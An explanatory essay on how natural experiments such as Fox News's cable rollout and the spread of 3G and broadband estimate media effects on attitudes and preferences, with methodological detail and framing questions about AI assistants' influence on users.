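# What natural experiments on media technology show about preference change, and what they imply for AI assistants

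## Preferences, attitudes and the logic of natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that exposes some people to something but leaves similar people unexposed, almost at random. Social scientists use natural experiments when they cannot run their own. They cannot make half a country grow up without television or broadband, but new media technologies usually reach some places before others, so researchers can compare places that have the technology with places that don't yet. The arrival of the Fox News Channel in American towns is one of the best-known cases, and it illustrates most of the ideas that later studies rely on and many of the problems they face.

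### Fox News on local cable

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a 24-hour news channel well to the right of its competitors, in October 1996. Most American towns had a single cable company with room for a limited number of channels, so Fox News had to win over the companies one at a time, and some signed much later than others. In the 28 states with usable data, AT&T Broadband, which had bought one of the early signers, carried the channel in 32.5% of its 1,955 towns by November 2000. Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5% of its 1,592 towns. Whether a household could watch Fox News therefore depended a good deal on the local cable company, and neighbouring towns often differed.

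In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), the economists DellaVigna and Kaplan matched cable listings to election returns for 9,256 towns. They compared the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had Fox News by 2000 with the change in towns that did not. Before adjustment, Republicans gained less in the Fox News towns (5.9 percentage points) than in the others (7.1 points). But the Fox News towns were larger and more urban, and their cable systems carried about 45 channels against 25 elsewhere, so their vote might well have changed differently even without Fox News. After weighting towns by votes cast and adjusting for demographics and the size of the cable system, they estimated that Fox News raised the Republican share by 0.4 points when they compared towns within the same congressional district, and by 0.7 points when they compared towns within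 the same county. They estimated that the channel, then available to about a third of the population, shifted some 200,000 votes nationwide, and about 10,750 in Florida, which George W. Bush officially won by 537.

The finding is credible, but it depends on the adjustments for town characteristics being right. If a lottery had decided which towns got Fox News, those adjustments would barely move the estimate. Instead, the weighted estimate starts at −0.25 points, rises to 0.27 with demographic controls and to 0.8 with cable controls, and settles at 0.4 or 0.7 only after geographic controls are added. An earlier draft found no effect, which DellaVigna and Kaplan attribute mainly to their having counted every town equally and kept several hundred towns with unreliable data, two choices they later reversed. In the finding's favour, a town's earlier voting no longer predicts whether it got Fox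 News once the full set of controls is applied. DellaVigna and Kaplan also ran placebo tests, which look for an "effect" in years when the channel could not have had one, and found nothing significant for 1988–1992 or 1992–1996. However, those tests cover only about 4,000 towns, and their standard errors (the usual measure of sampling uncertainty) are around 0.3 points, not far below the smaller estimate of 0.4.

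AI assistants, the conversational programs that answer questions, draft text and give advice, raise a similar question. How much does an assistant influence what its users want and believe, and how confidently can anyone rule out a large influence? The second part needs its own answer because failing to find an effect is different from excluding one. The simplest weighted comparison in the Fox News study found no effect, but it was too imprecise to exclude a half-point Republican gain, which is roughly what the better comparisons found. For AI, the answers also matter to how the systems are designed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that it is futile to build AI to satisfy human preferences without acknowledging that AI can also change them.

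### Beliefs, attitudes and preferences

A belief is what a person takes to be true. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, such as a government or a policy, and researchers usually measure it by survey. A preference is what a person wants or would choose. Preferences are comparative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their form as "A prefers X to Y". Preference change is the difference between the preferences a person has and those the same person would have had without the exposure under study. Comparing this year's preferences with last year's is not enough to measure it, because tastes also change for other reasons.

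A woman who drives to work thinks the bus takes an hour (a belief), has a low opinion of the bus company (an attitude) and would rather drive (a preference). If she learns from a timetable that the bus takes forty minutes, but keeps driving and still prefers to, only her belief has changed. Now suppose her car is in the garage for two months, and she enjoys reading on the bus so much that she keeps taking it once the car is back, even though she knows it is slower. Her preference has changed, compared with the one she would have had if the car had not broken down. Suppose instead that the bus company owns her travel app and uses it to hide the quick driving routes. She then takes the bus because she has been manipulated, and she may still want to get to work fast, as she always did.

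She could also have switched to the bus because of something she learned from the timetable. Her choice between bus and car would then have changed while her underlying wish for a short journey stayed the same. An observer who only counts passengers cannot tell this case from the other two.

Researchers define preference differently. Franklin and colleagues define it broadly, as any conscious or unconscious process that brings about liking or disliking, which includes what a survey researcher would call an attitude. A narrower sense that separates preferences from attitudes is more useful for reading media studies, because a voter can come to like a party less and still prefer it to the other one.

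Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, typically covertly, rather than by informing it. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes guilt trips, gaslighting and peer pressure among its everyday examples, but philosophers have not agreed on what unites them. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. Accounts built on hidden influence or on the bypassing of reason have run into counterexamples, because the target of a guilt trip often knows what is going on, and a good swindle needs a victim who can draw inferences. The definition above therefore says "typically covertly" and includes exploiting judgement as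 well as bypassing it.

Most studies of media effects infer preferences from survey answers or votes. They do not observe preferences directly, still less manipulation. Economists call the preferences people report stated preferences, and those inferred from their choices revealed preferences. Franklin and colleagues describe the weaknesses of both. People may not answer honestly, and the wording of a question can sway them. People also choose with limited time and knowledge, so a choice may reflect a mistake. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that an observer cannot use behaviour alone, without normative assumptions, to work out both how rational people are and what they want.

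The Fox News result does not show why viewers changed their votes. A viewer who switched to Bush may have learned something true about him, may have failed to discount the channel's slant, or may have come to care more about issues on which Republicans were strong. In *Persuasion*, a review of the empirical evidence, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) distinguish belief-based theories, in which a message works by changing what people think is true, whether or not they reason well about it, from preference-based theories, in which it changes behaviour by some other route. The difference matters for welfare because, in a simple belief-based model with one fully rational receiver, persuasive messages cannot leave that person worse off. That guarantee does not hold when persuasion works through emotion or changed wants.

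DellaVigna and Kaplan also found a gain of about 0.7 points for Republican Senate candidates, although Fox News barely covered most of those races. That looks more like a general shift to the right than a new opinion of one candidate. But turnout also rose, mainly in Democratic districts, so part of the Republican gain probably came from people who would otherwise not have voted, some of whom may have preferred the Republicans all along.

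### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

The effect of Fox News on a particular viewer is the difference between how that person votes after watching and how the same person would have voted without it. If Y_t(u) is the outcome for person u with the exposure and Y_c(u) the outcome without it, the effect is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). We can never observe both outcomes for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

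The statistical solution to this problem is to estimate an average effect instead of each individual's effect. The average effect across a population equals the average of Y_t minus the average of Y_c, and a researcher can estimate those two averages from different people. This works only if the exposed and unexposed groups are each representative of the population. Random assignment ensures this, but when people choose their own exposure, the groups may not be representative.

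People choose their media, so a difference between a channel's viewers and other people does not show that the channel caused it. In 2000, 37.5% of people who had watched Fox News in the past week called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of those who had not. The channel may have made some viewers Republican, or Republicans may have sought it out. Similarly, a 2003 survey by Kull, Ramsay and Lewis found that 33% of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that the United States had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, compared with 22% of the whole sample. If the channel caused this gap, it convinced about 14% of the viewers who did not already hold the belief. But people inclined to believe it could equally have been more likely to watch.

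Self-selection can also make an effect look smaller than it is. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), the popular background to that year's economics award, gives an example from research on schooling. American men with an extra year of education earned about 7% more. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used birthdays as a natural experiment to estimate how much schooling itself raised earnings. Children born early in the year reach the legal school-leaving age at an earlier point in their schooling, so they can leave with less of it, and nobody chooses a birthday for that reason. Their estimate was 9%, higher than the raw gap, even though one would expect part of that gap to reflect talent and ambition. In the Fox News study, the raw comparison of towns also gave too low an estimate.

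Holland also insisted that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. For Fox News, the alternative was whatever people would otherwise have watched, or no news at all. For an AI assistant, it might be using a search engine, asking a friend or writing unaided, and the size of the effect may depend on which of these the assistant replaces.

### Ways of stating the size of an effect

The gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points is an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered or assigned an exposure, whether or not people took it up. It covers everyone who voted in a Fox News town, including the majority who never watched the channel. This is the right measure of the effect on an election, but it greatly understates the effect of watching on a viewer because it also averages in the people who did not watch.

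To get from the offer to the exposure, researchers treat the offer as an instrument, meaning a factor that shifts exposure and affects the outcome only through exposure. They first measure how much the offer raised exposure, and then divide:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ change in exposure

The complier effect is the average effect on the people whose exposure the offer changed. Angrist and Guido Imbens worked out in the 1990s when this division is valid, and the Nobel Prize background illustrates their reasoning with a computing course. Some people would have taken the course without the offer, and others would never take it. The offer doesn't affect whether either group takes the course, so the researcher can't learn from the data what the course does for them. The researcher can work out how many compliers there are, but not who they are.

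In a hypothetical example, two matched towns have 1,000 adults each, and a new channel reaches only one of them. In that town, 200 people watch the channel and 620 support some policy, compared with 600 supporters in the other town. Access to the channel has raised viewing by 20 percentage points and support by 2, so the complier effect is 2 ÷ 0.20, or 10 percentage points.

That figure still understates how persuasive the channel was, because most viewers supported the policy already and had nowhere to move. The persuasion rate corrects for them. It is the share of exposed people not already persuaded whom the exposure persuades:

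f = (change in outcome ÷ change in exposure) × 1 ÷ (share not already persuaded)

In the example, f is 0.10 × 1 ÷ 0.40, or 25%. If viewers initially supported the policy at the same rate as everyone else, counting them gives the same answer, because 80 of the 200 viewers did not support it at first and 20 of those 80 came to support it.

Studies that measure attitudes on scales instead of as yes-or-no outcomes usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread that makes different scales comparable. A yes-or-no outcome with 60% support has an SD of about 49 percentage points, so the example converts as follows.

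| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat effect | 62% − 60% | 2 points |
| Complier effect | 2 points ÷ 0.20 | 10 points |
| Intention-to-treat effect in SD | 2 ÷ 49 | 0.04 SD |
| Complier effect in SD | 10 ÷ 49 | 0.20 SD |
| Persuasion rate | 0.10 ÷ 0.40 | 25% |

All five rows describe the same 20 people. The same data could be reported as "0.04 SD" or "a quarter of persuadable viewers", and much apparent disagreement between studies comes from such differences in reporting.

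SD units can also mislead, because the reported size of an effect depends on which SD is used. DellaVigna and Kaplan put the Fox News effect at between a tenth and a sixth of an SD, using the SD of vote swings across towns, which is about 4 points. Individual votes vary far more, with an SD of about 50 points for a roughly even two-way choice. By that measure, the same effect is about 0.01 SD.

The persuasion rate also comes from the Fox News study, where it depends heavily on how watching is defined. One audience measure, from viewing diaries, counts only people who watched for at least one full half-hour block in a week. On that measure, the channel's availability on cable raised its audience by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points. A looser measure counts anyone who recalled watching in the past seven days. DellaVigna and Kaplan had no direct estimate for it in most of their sample, so they scaled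 up the diary figures and got 8.6 to 12.7 points. They also adapted the persuasion formula to allow for non-voters, whom the channel could bring to the polls. Under the looser measure, Fox News persuaded an estimated 3% to 8% of the viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican, compared with 11% to 28% under the stricter one. The 28% estimate has a standard error of 10 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends to about 48%. The study therefore estimates the shift in a town's vote to within a point, but the effect on individual viewers could be anywhere from slight to very large.

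Even so, the persuasion rate makes some comparisons fairer. DellaVigna and Gentzkow compare Fox News with a field experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen Virginians a free subscription to *The Washington Post*. The subscription raised the reported Democratic vote share by 11.2 points, 28 times the effect of Fox News on a town. But nearly everyone given the subscription received the paper, while cable availability turned few people into regular viewers. The persuasion rates, which account for this difference in exposure, are about 20% for the newspaper and 12% for Fox News. Neither number is very firm. DellaVigna and Kaplan, who treated non-voters differently, had earlier calculated a rate of 11% from the same newspaper experiment.

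The division also rests on assumptions that can fail. Cable systems had limited space, so Fox News often replaced another channel, and where it did, the difference between towns includes the effect of losing that channel. Viewers also talk to their neighbours. If such a conversation changed the vote of a neighbour who never watched, the formula counts that change as a viewer's and overstates the effect of watching on viewers.

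The persuasion rate itself has a subtler problem. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the true rate as the probability that a person takes the action with the message, given that the same person would not have taken it without the message. The usual formula recovers this rate only under conditions that often fail. One is that the message drives no one away, because people it repels would offset converts in the total. Another is that compliers are as likely as everyone else to be already persuaded, because the formula takes its numerator from compliers but its "share not already persuaded" from the whole population. Suppose that in the invented town all 200 viewers had started out against the policy and 100 of them came round. The true rate among them is 50%, but the formula divides 0.50 by the town's share not already persuaded, 0.40, and gives 125%. According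 to the paper's published abstract, the common measure often overstates the causal rate.

*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) separates the forward rate, which is the persuasion rate above, from a backward rate. The backward rate uses the same data to measure what share of the exposed people who now hold the view hold it because of the exposure. In the original example, 140 viewers end up supporting the policy and 20 of them do so because of the channel, so the backward rate is 14%. The backward rate is the relevant one for estimating how much of current opinion a technology is responsible for.

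Jun and Lee also show how little a natural experiment may reveal about people it did not reach. In the original example, 400 people would not have supported the policy without the channel. Of those, 80 watched and 20 changed their minds. The other 320 never watched. The persuasion rate for the whole town could be anywhere from 5% (20 in 400), if watching would have persuaded none of the 320, to 85% (340 in 400), if it would have persuaded all of them. If the researcher knows how many people watched but not how many of the viewers supported the policy, the upper limit rises to 100%. It drops below that only when the share of people exposed is larger than the share who end up holding the view.

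## How a staggered rollout is turned into a causal estimate

The Fox News study compared two elections, but broadband and mobile internet spread over many years, and each year some places gained access while others did not. Researchers call this a staggered rollout. It gives them many comparisons instead of one, which they usually pool in a single regression. For example, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) followed the spread of third-generation (3G) mobile networks through 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. 3G was the first mobile technology that let people browse the web freely and stream video on a phone.

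### From coverage maps to a regression

Researchers use maps of 3G coverage in each year to calculate the share of each region's population that could have used 3G. Hjort and Tian (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Connectivity in Developing Countries*, point out a known weakness of such maps, which is that network operators report their own coverage. The maps also show who could get a signal, not who used it, so the result is an intention-to-treat effect.

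Guriev and colleagues then used the map to link each answer in the Gallup World Poll to 3G coverage in the respondent's region. About 840,000 people gave their opinions of their governments in the poll over the decade.

With only two regions and two years, the estimate is a simple difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the region that gained 3G) − (change in the region that did not)

Suppose that confidence in the government falls from 50% to 44% in a region that gains 3G, and from 60% to 57% in a region that does not. The estimated effect is −6 − (−3), or −3 percentage points. This subtraction removes both the initial ten-point gap between the regions and the three-point fall they shared.

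A regression does the same for thousands of regions at once. Its usual form is

Y_irt = β·C_rt + α_r + γ_t + δ·X_irt + ε_irt

Y_irt is the answer of person i in region r and year t, and C_rt is the share of the region with coverage, from 0 to 1. The place fixed effect, α_r, is a separate constant for each region that accounts for everything about it that stays the same, such as a long tradition of distrusting the capital. The year fixed effect, γ_t, accounts for whatever affected all regions alike, such as a global recession. X_irt stands for measured characteristics that might distort the comparison, such as age, income and local unemployment, and ε_irt is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of going from no coverage to full coverage, so if a region's coverage rises by 40 percentage points, its average answer should change by 0.4β.

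A worldwide year effect cannot absorb a corruption scandal in one country, so researchers give every country its own effect for every year, which means they compare regions only with others in the same country. Guriev and colleagues found that their results held up when they did this. But these fixed effects can also absorb part of what the technology does. If 3G in the cities changes how national politicians campaign, and the whole country hears the new message, regions without 3G will change too, and β will leave out this equilibrium effect.

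### Parallel trends

The estimate is causal only if, without the technology, the regions that gained coverage would have changed by the same amount as the comparison regions. This is the parallel-trends assumption, and it allows regions to start from different levels. Researchers can't verify it directly because they can't observe what would have happened without the technology. It could plausibly fail because operators tend to build first where they expect paying customers, and a district that is getting richer and younger may be changing its politics anyway.

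Researchers therefore look at the years before the technology arrived. An event-study plot aligns regions by arrival date instead of calendar year and shows the difference between newly connected regions and the others in each year before and after. If the assumption holds, the plotted line should be flat before arrival. Guriev and colleagues did this for regions where coverage rose sharply. They found no change in government approval beforehand and a drop afterwards of about the same size as their main regression estimate.

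A flat trend before the network arrives is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the effect of a second change that arrived at the same time, such as a new road or power line. The trend can also look flat only because the data are too noisy to show a slope. When the effect under study is a few percentage points, a drift of half a point a year would matter a good deal, and many surveys could not detect it.

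Another check uses placebo outcomes, which the technology should not affect. Guriev and colleagues chose confidence in the local police, because people can see for themselves how their police behave. 3G had no effect on it. Changes in general life satisfaction or in pessimism about the future did not explain their result either. They also tested the older 2G networks as a placebo treatment. These networks carried texts but very little internet, and they did not reduce approval. Together these checks are evidence against a general worsening of mood in newly connected regions. They would not detect a local grievance aimed only at the national government, such as anger over a fuel tax that hit those regions hardest.

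### When the effect grows over time

Even with parallel trends, the pooled regression can give a wrong estimate. Suppose there are two regions and three periods, and the early region gets the technology in period 2 and the late region in period 3. Without the technology, the outcome would stay at zero in both regions, so any departure from zero is the technology's effect.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
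|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late region | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every effect is positive: 1 and then 3 in the early region, and 1 in the late region. Their average is about 1.7.

Between periods 1 and 2, only the early region gains the technology. It rises by 1 while the untreated late region rises by 0, so the comparison gives +1. Between periods 2 and 3, only the late region gains the technology, and the regression uses the early region as its control. The late region rises by 1, but the early region rises by 2 because the effect there is still growing, so the comparison gives 1 − 2, or −1. The pooled regression averages the two estimates and gives an effect of 0.

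Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that this happens in general. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) explains that the pooled estimate is a weighted average of every two-group, two-period comparison the data allow. Some of these comparisons use already-treated places as controls, and econometricians now call them "forbidden comparisons".

The same failure appears in the weights that the regression puts on the true effects. In the example, it gives the early region's first effect a weight of 1, the late region's effect a weight of ½, and the early region's second effect a weight of −½:

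1 × 1 + ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = 0

The larger the early region's later effect, the lower the estimate. If that region had reached 5 instead of 3, the regression would have given −1. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), showed that the effects most at risk of a negative weight are those in places that adopted early and those in the last periods of the data. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) warns that the estimate can also be positive when every true effect is negative.

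This matters for media technology because attitudes and preferences may shift slowly, over years of use. If they do, the pooled regression underweights the long-run effects or counts them with the wrong sign, and it may produce a null result even when the influence is large and growing. The Fox News study largely avoids this problem because the channel had only just launched at the time of the 1996 election, so hardly any already-exposed towns could serve as controls.

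The modern remedy is to compare places that have the technology only with places that do not yet have it. In the method of Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, researchers group places by the date they got the technology, make this comparison for each group in each period from then on, and then average the results with weights they choose explicitly. For the two regions above, this gives +1 for period 2 but no estimate for period 3, because by then both regions have the technology. If there were a third region that never got it and stayed at 0, the method would recover all three effects and their average of 1.7. The pooled regression with the same three regions would give 1, because its weight on the early region's second effect would be zero.

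Clean comparisons discard data, so the newer estimates are often less precise, as *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) notes. The paper proposes tests of whether the effect follows the same path after arrival in every group of places. If it does, researchers can keep a pooled regression, as long as they estimate a separate effect for each period since arrival. In the two-region example, that would give the correct answers, 1 and 3.

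Guriev and colleagues report that the effect of 3G was fairly stable over the decade they studied, which makes a severe error of this kind less likely. But an effect can be the same size in 2010 and 2016 and still grow the longer a region has had coverage.

### Lightning and rights of way

Researchers who doubt that the timing of a rollout was close to random can look for an instrument that sped up or slowed down construction. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei used lightning in their study of 2G networks in Africa, and Guriev and colleagues applied the same instrument to 3G. Lightning causes power surges, which make mobile networks more expensive to run and maintain, so coverage spreads more slowly where strikes are frequent.

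Suppose that coverage grows by 60 percentage points over a decade in regions with little lightning and by 40 points in regions with a lot, while confidence in the government falls by 3 points in the first group and by 2 in the second. The regions with little lightning gained 20 more points of coverage and lost 1 more point of confidence. Dividing −1 by 0.20 gives an estimated effect of −5 points for a move from no coverage to full coverage. This is the complier calculation again, so the estimate applies to places where lightning affected the expansion of coverage. Using lightning as an instrument, Guriev and colleagues confirmed their difference-in-differences results.

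The division is valid only under the exclusion assumption, which here means that attitudes would have followed the same path in regions with much and little lightning if 3G had spread equally fast in both. This could fail in several ways. Stormy regions are often warm, wet and dependent on farming, so a fall in crop prices could turn them against the government. Lightning can also damage power lines, and if it slowed the spread of 2G too, the estimate may mix the effects of two technologies, though Guriev and colleagues found that their main results did not change when they controlled for 2G coverage.

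Hjort and Tian describe studies that use the same instrument, lightning, to estimate the effect of 3G on employment in 14 countries and on COVID-19 cases in Indonesia. If 3G creates jobs, and people with new jobs think differently of their government, the exclusion assumption still holds, but the estimated effect of 3G on views of government combines the effect of employment with the effect of anything people read or watched. The assumption fails if lightning affects jobs or health by some route other than 3G.

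In the United States, researchers have used right-of-way rules to estimate how broadband affects political attitudes. A company needs permission to lay cable along a road or hang it from poles, and the fees, delays and conditions vary by state. Stricter rules raise the cost of building and so tend to leave residents with less broadband. The exclusion assumption is that the rules are unrelated to residents' political attitudes except through broadband.

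This assumption is harder to believe than the one about lightning. Elected politicians write the rules, and a state whose rules favor cable companies may differ from others in its voters, taxes and economic growth. The rules can also affect cable television, so the estimate could include the effects of channels such as Fox News. If the rules don't change during the study, place fixed effects absorb them, which leaves researchers comparing one state with another. Changes in the rules give a better design. Hjort and Tian mention a study of 4G and farming that used the staggered introduction of right-of-way policies in India.

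### A dispute over 560 metres

These methods require researchers to know who had access, and a dispute about jobs in Africa shows how much that can matter. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, studied the undersea cables that reached the continent around 2010. Each cable sped up the internet in places on the national fibre network, so they compared people living close to a fibre line with people living further away, before and after the cable arrived. They found large gains in employment in three sets of surveys covering 12 countries.

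Roodman (2024), in a comment also titled *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, re-examined the location data. Hjort and Poulsen had counted people as treated if they lived within 0.005 degrees (about 560 metres) of a fibre line, and used people farther away, up to about 11 kilometres, as controls. But hardly any of the data were that precise. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), one of the three sources, shift their published locations by up to 2 kilometres in towns and usually up to 5 in the countryside to protect privacy. Afrobarometer, another source, gave only place names, which Hjort and Poulsen had converted into coordinates themselves. In seven of nine countries, at least one of their locations fell outside the country's borders.

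The zones were also a poor way to separate people with broadband from people without it. With Hjort and Poulsen's coordinates, 52% of the Afrobarometer respondents in the treatment zone lived in places with a strong 3G signal in 2014, compared with 69% in the control zone. Roodman switched to coordinates from AidData, a research group that had two people code each place independently, and widened the zones to 0.1 degrees for treatment and 0.2 for control. The share then rose to 75% in the treatment zone and fell to 33% in the control zone.

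The table gives the estimated effect on employment, in percentage points. The second column of results uses corrected data with the same narrow zones as the first. The last two use the wide zones, measured either from fibre lines or from the network's junctions (nodes).

| Survey | Original | Corrected data | Wide zones, from lines | Wide zones, from nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
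| Afrobarometer | 7.7 | 0.6 | 3.8 | −2.6 |
| South African labour force survey | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Weighted average | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Relocating respondents and making some smaller corrections to the sample removed nearly all of the Afrobarometer effect. Redrawing the zones removed the South African effect. The remaining effect comes mainly from the DHS, whose surveys before and after the cable are almost nine years apart, long enough for many other things to have changed.

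One might expect an overly narrow zone to be a cautious choice, since errors in classifying people usually shrink an estimate towards zero. Roodman shows why that can be wrong. Let t be a person's recorded treatment status, t* the true one, β the true effect and ε everything else that affects employment. In a simple comparison of the two zones, the estimate tends towards

β × Cov(t, t*) ÷ Var(t) + Cov(t, ε) ÷ Var(t)

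As the zone gets narrower than the errors in the map, recorded status carries less information about true status, and the first term shrinks to zero. The second term, bias, may not shrink. For example, more than 90% of Africa's fibre lines run along roads, so people recorded as living beside a fibre line may have better job prospects just because they live near a road.

Roodman also found a measurement error that looked like an effect. Hjort and Poulsen had reported that places near fibre lines became brighter at night in satellite images. The cables arrived in different years, but in nearly every country the brightness near the lines jumped between 2009 and 2010, when the US Air Force's data switched from one satellite to another. A staggered rollout makes such errors easier to spot, because the timing of a real effect should depend on when each cable arrived.

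The reanalysis leaves open whether fast internet creates jobs. Its standard error is 0.9 points in the main text and 0.7 in the introduction. With the larger figure, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.4 points to a gain of about 2.3. More fundamentally, with the wide zones, Roodman could not detect that the cables raised internet speed or use more near the network than further away. If exposure did not differ, we can learn little about its effect by comparing employment in the two zones. Roodman concedes that no definition of the zones is conclusively best, and the two network experts who suggested alternatives did so without much confidence.

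In *A (partial) replication study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, Sangnier (2023) used the published data and code to reproduce most of the results he could test, but not the South African estimates behind the claim that the gains went to skilled work. When he left South Africa out of the Afrobarometer sample, the estimate from that sample fell by about 40% and was no longer statistically significant. This critique and Roodman's are not fully independent, since Open Philanthropy employed Roodman and helped to fund Sangnier.

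Hjort and Poulsen do not appear to have published a reply, although Hjort gave Roodman data, code and comments on a draft. The nearest thing to a reply is a review in which Hjort and Tian repeat the 2019 findings without mentioning Roodman's paper. They do acknowledge that a connection's reach varies so much with local conditions that it is very difficult to define a radius on technical grounds.

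This problem affects Guriev and colleagues' estimate less because they need to know only which region a respondent lived in. However, their estimate averages over people with and without a signal.

### Content and individuals

Coverage brings news sites, social media, video, messaging, online shopping and perhaps a job all at once, so a rollout study estimates their combined effect. Researchers can partly separate the contributions by checking where the effect is larger. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G lowered approval of governments only where the internet was uncensored, which suggests that political content mattered. But that content included both accurate reports of corruption and false stories, and the researchers lacked the data to test systematically how much the false stories contributed.

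Researchers also cannot tell from an average effect what happened to a particular person. A 2-point fall in confidence in the government could mean that 2 people in 100 lost it, or that 20 lost it and 18 gained it. Researchers cannot tell which happened from surveys that interview different people each year.

These estimates may not show that anyone's opinion changed. Hjort and Tian cite a study by Marco Strazzeri that found access to fast internet led many more Nigerians to move away. If the people who leave a region are those who trusted the government most, average trust there will fall even if nobody changes their mind.

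## What broadband and smartphone rollouts did to political attitudes

Between 2008 and 2017, 3G reached a further 39% of the people in the average region that Guriev and colleagues studied. They estimate that this lowered the share of residents with confidence in their national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. Allowing for sampling error, the fall could be as small as 1 point or as large as 4. Going from no coverage to full coverage would lower confidence by 6.3 points, or about 0.13 SD. They also estimate that the expansion raised the share of residents who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%.

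Guriev and colleagues combined four survey questions, on the government, the courts, elections and corruption, into one index of approval. A decade of 3G lowered the index about as much as a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment. The effect on confidence was larger in rural areas, at 3.5 points, and people with a university education showed no drop in approval.

### Where governments lost approval and where they gained it

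3G lowered approval of government only where the internet was uncensored. In countries that censored it, such as Russia, Turkey and Vietnam, 3G still brought more people online at home, so internet use alone cannot explain the drop elsewhere.

Among countries with an uncensored internet, the effect of internet coverage on confidence in the government depended on what people could already read and watch without it. Where the press was relatively free, going from no coverage to full coverage lowered confidence by about 3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Where the government controlled the press but not the internet, confidence fell by about 15 points.

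In the least corrupt countries, 3G raised approval of the government instead of lowering it. Guriev and colleagues ranked 104 countries by how much the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, wrote about corruption in its country reports, and divided them into 13 groups of eight. The gain appeared in the least corrupt group (Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom). A result this strong was extremely rare when they ranked the countries at random 500 times. The gain remains if the next five countries are added to the group, but disappears once the United States, in 14th place, is included. One explanation is that people online found their governments less corrupt than they had expected.

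The placebo test with the older 2G networks is harder to interpret than the others. Full 2G coverage raised the approval index by 5.6 points, almost exactly as much as full 3G coverage lowered it. Guriev and colleagues suggest that people gave the government credit for new infrastructure. If so, people probably gave it some credit for 3G too, and what they saw online lowered approval by more than the estimate shows. The result could also mean that regions gaining a network differ from others in ways the controls miss, though controlling for 2G coverage barely changes the estimate for 3G.

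A phone network without web browsing may also carry political content. According to *The political consequences of Africa's mobile revolution* (2025), remote rural Africans who spoke regularly by phone with relatives in the city came to trust the government less, because they heard how hard city life was. The evidence comes from the spread of mobile coverage across the continent and from surveys and focus groups in Ghana.

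A second reservation concerns trends before 3G arrived. Guriev and colleagues found none, but they calculated that their test could reliably detect only trends of about 1.9 points a year or more, roughly half the effect they were measuring. A slower decline could have gone undetected and, over several years, produced much of the apparent effect. However, their estimates for the years before arrival are close to zero, so the test has limited sensitivity but shows no sign of an earlier trend.

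### How persuasive was mobile internet?

To compare 3G with other media, we can treat it as carrying a single message, roughly "do not trust your government". The people it could persuade are the 51% who had confidence in the government. The persuasion rate is then

(0.025 ÷ 0.39) × (1 ÷ 0.51) ≈ 0.13

or about 13%, close to the 12% that DellaVigna and Gentzkow give for Fox News. The similarity shouldn't count for much, because this calculation treats everyone with a signal as exposed to the message.

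People with 3G coverage also need a smartphone and a subscription to get online through it. Guriev and colleagues collected data on smartphone ownership in 63 countries and found that it rose by about 7 percentage points for every 10-point rise in coverage. Dividing the persuasion rate by 0.7 to account for this raises it from 13% to 18%. Their own calculation, which uses the approval index instead of the single question about confidence, gives 17.6%.

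They call this figure an upper bound because phone owners pass on what they see. In March 2017, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny posted a YouTube film about alleged corruption by Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev. Two weeks later, a survey by Navalny's foundation found that 9.6% of Russians who had never used the internet had seen the film on someone else's device or heard about it. If every smartphone exposes two people to the message, the persuasion rate halves to about 9%.

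But 17.6% is an upper bound only if everyone who gets a smartphone sees criticism of the government. Someone who uses the phone for football scores and family photos may see very little. If only half of the new owners saw any criticism, and nobody passed it on, the rate among those who saw it would be about 35%. No one measured how much political content people saw, so the data are compatible with a wide range of rates.

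The estimates based on lightning strikes are much higher: 74% across all countries and 115% in the poorer half. The second is possible only if several people share what they see on each phone, and Guriev and colleagues take it as evidence that they do. They also argue that people in regions where lightning held back 3G may have been less informed to begin with, and so more responsive. Alternatively, lightning may be related to trends in approval in some way other than through 3G, which would make the estimates too large.

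### Votes and turnout

Guriev and colleagues studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European countries to find out whether lower approval led to fewer votes for governments. The share of people with 3G coverage in an average district rose from 37% to 90% over the decade. They estimate that this increase reduced the ruling party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points, from an average of 30%. Right-wing populist parties gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, from averages of 13.6% and 6.5%. The gain for all populists together was only 6.1 points, because the estimate for populist parties that fit neither label was negative.

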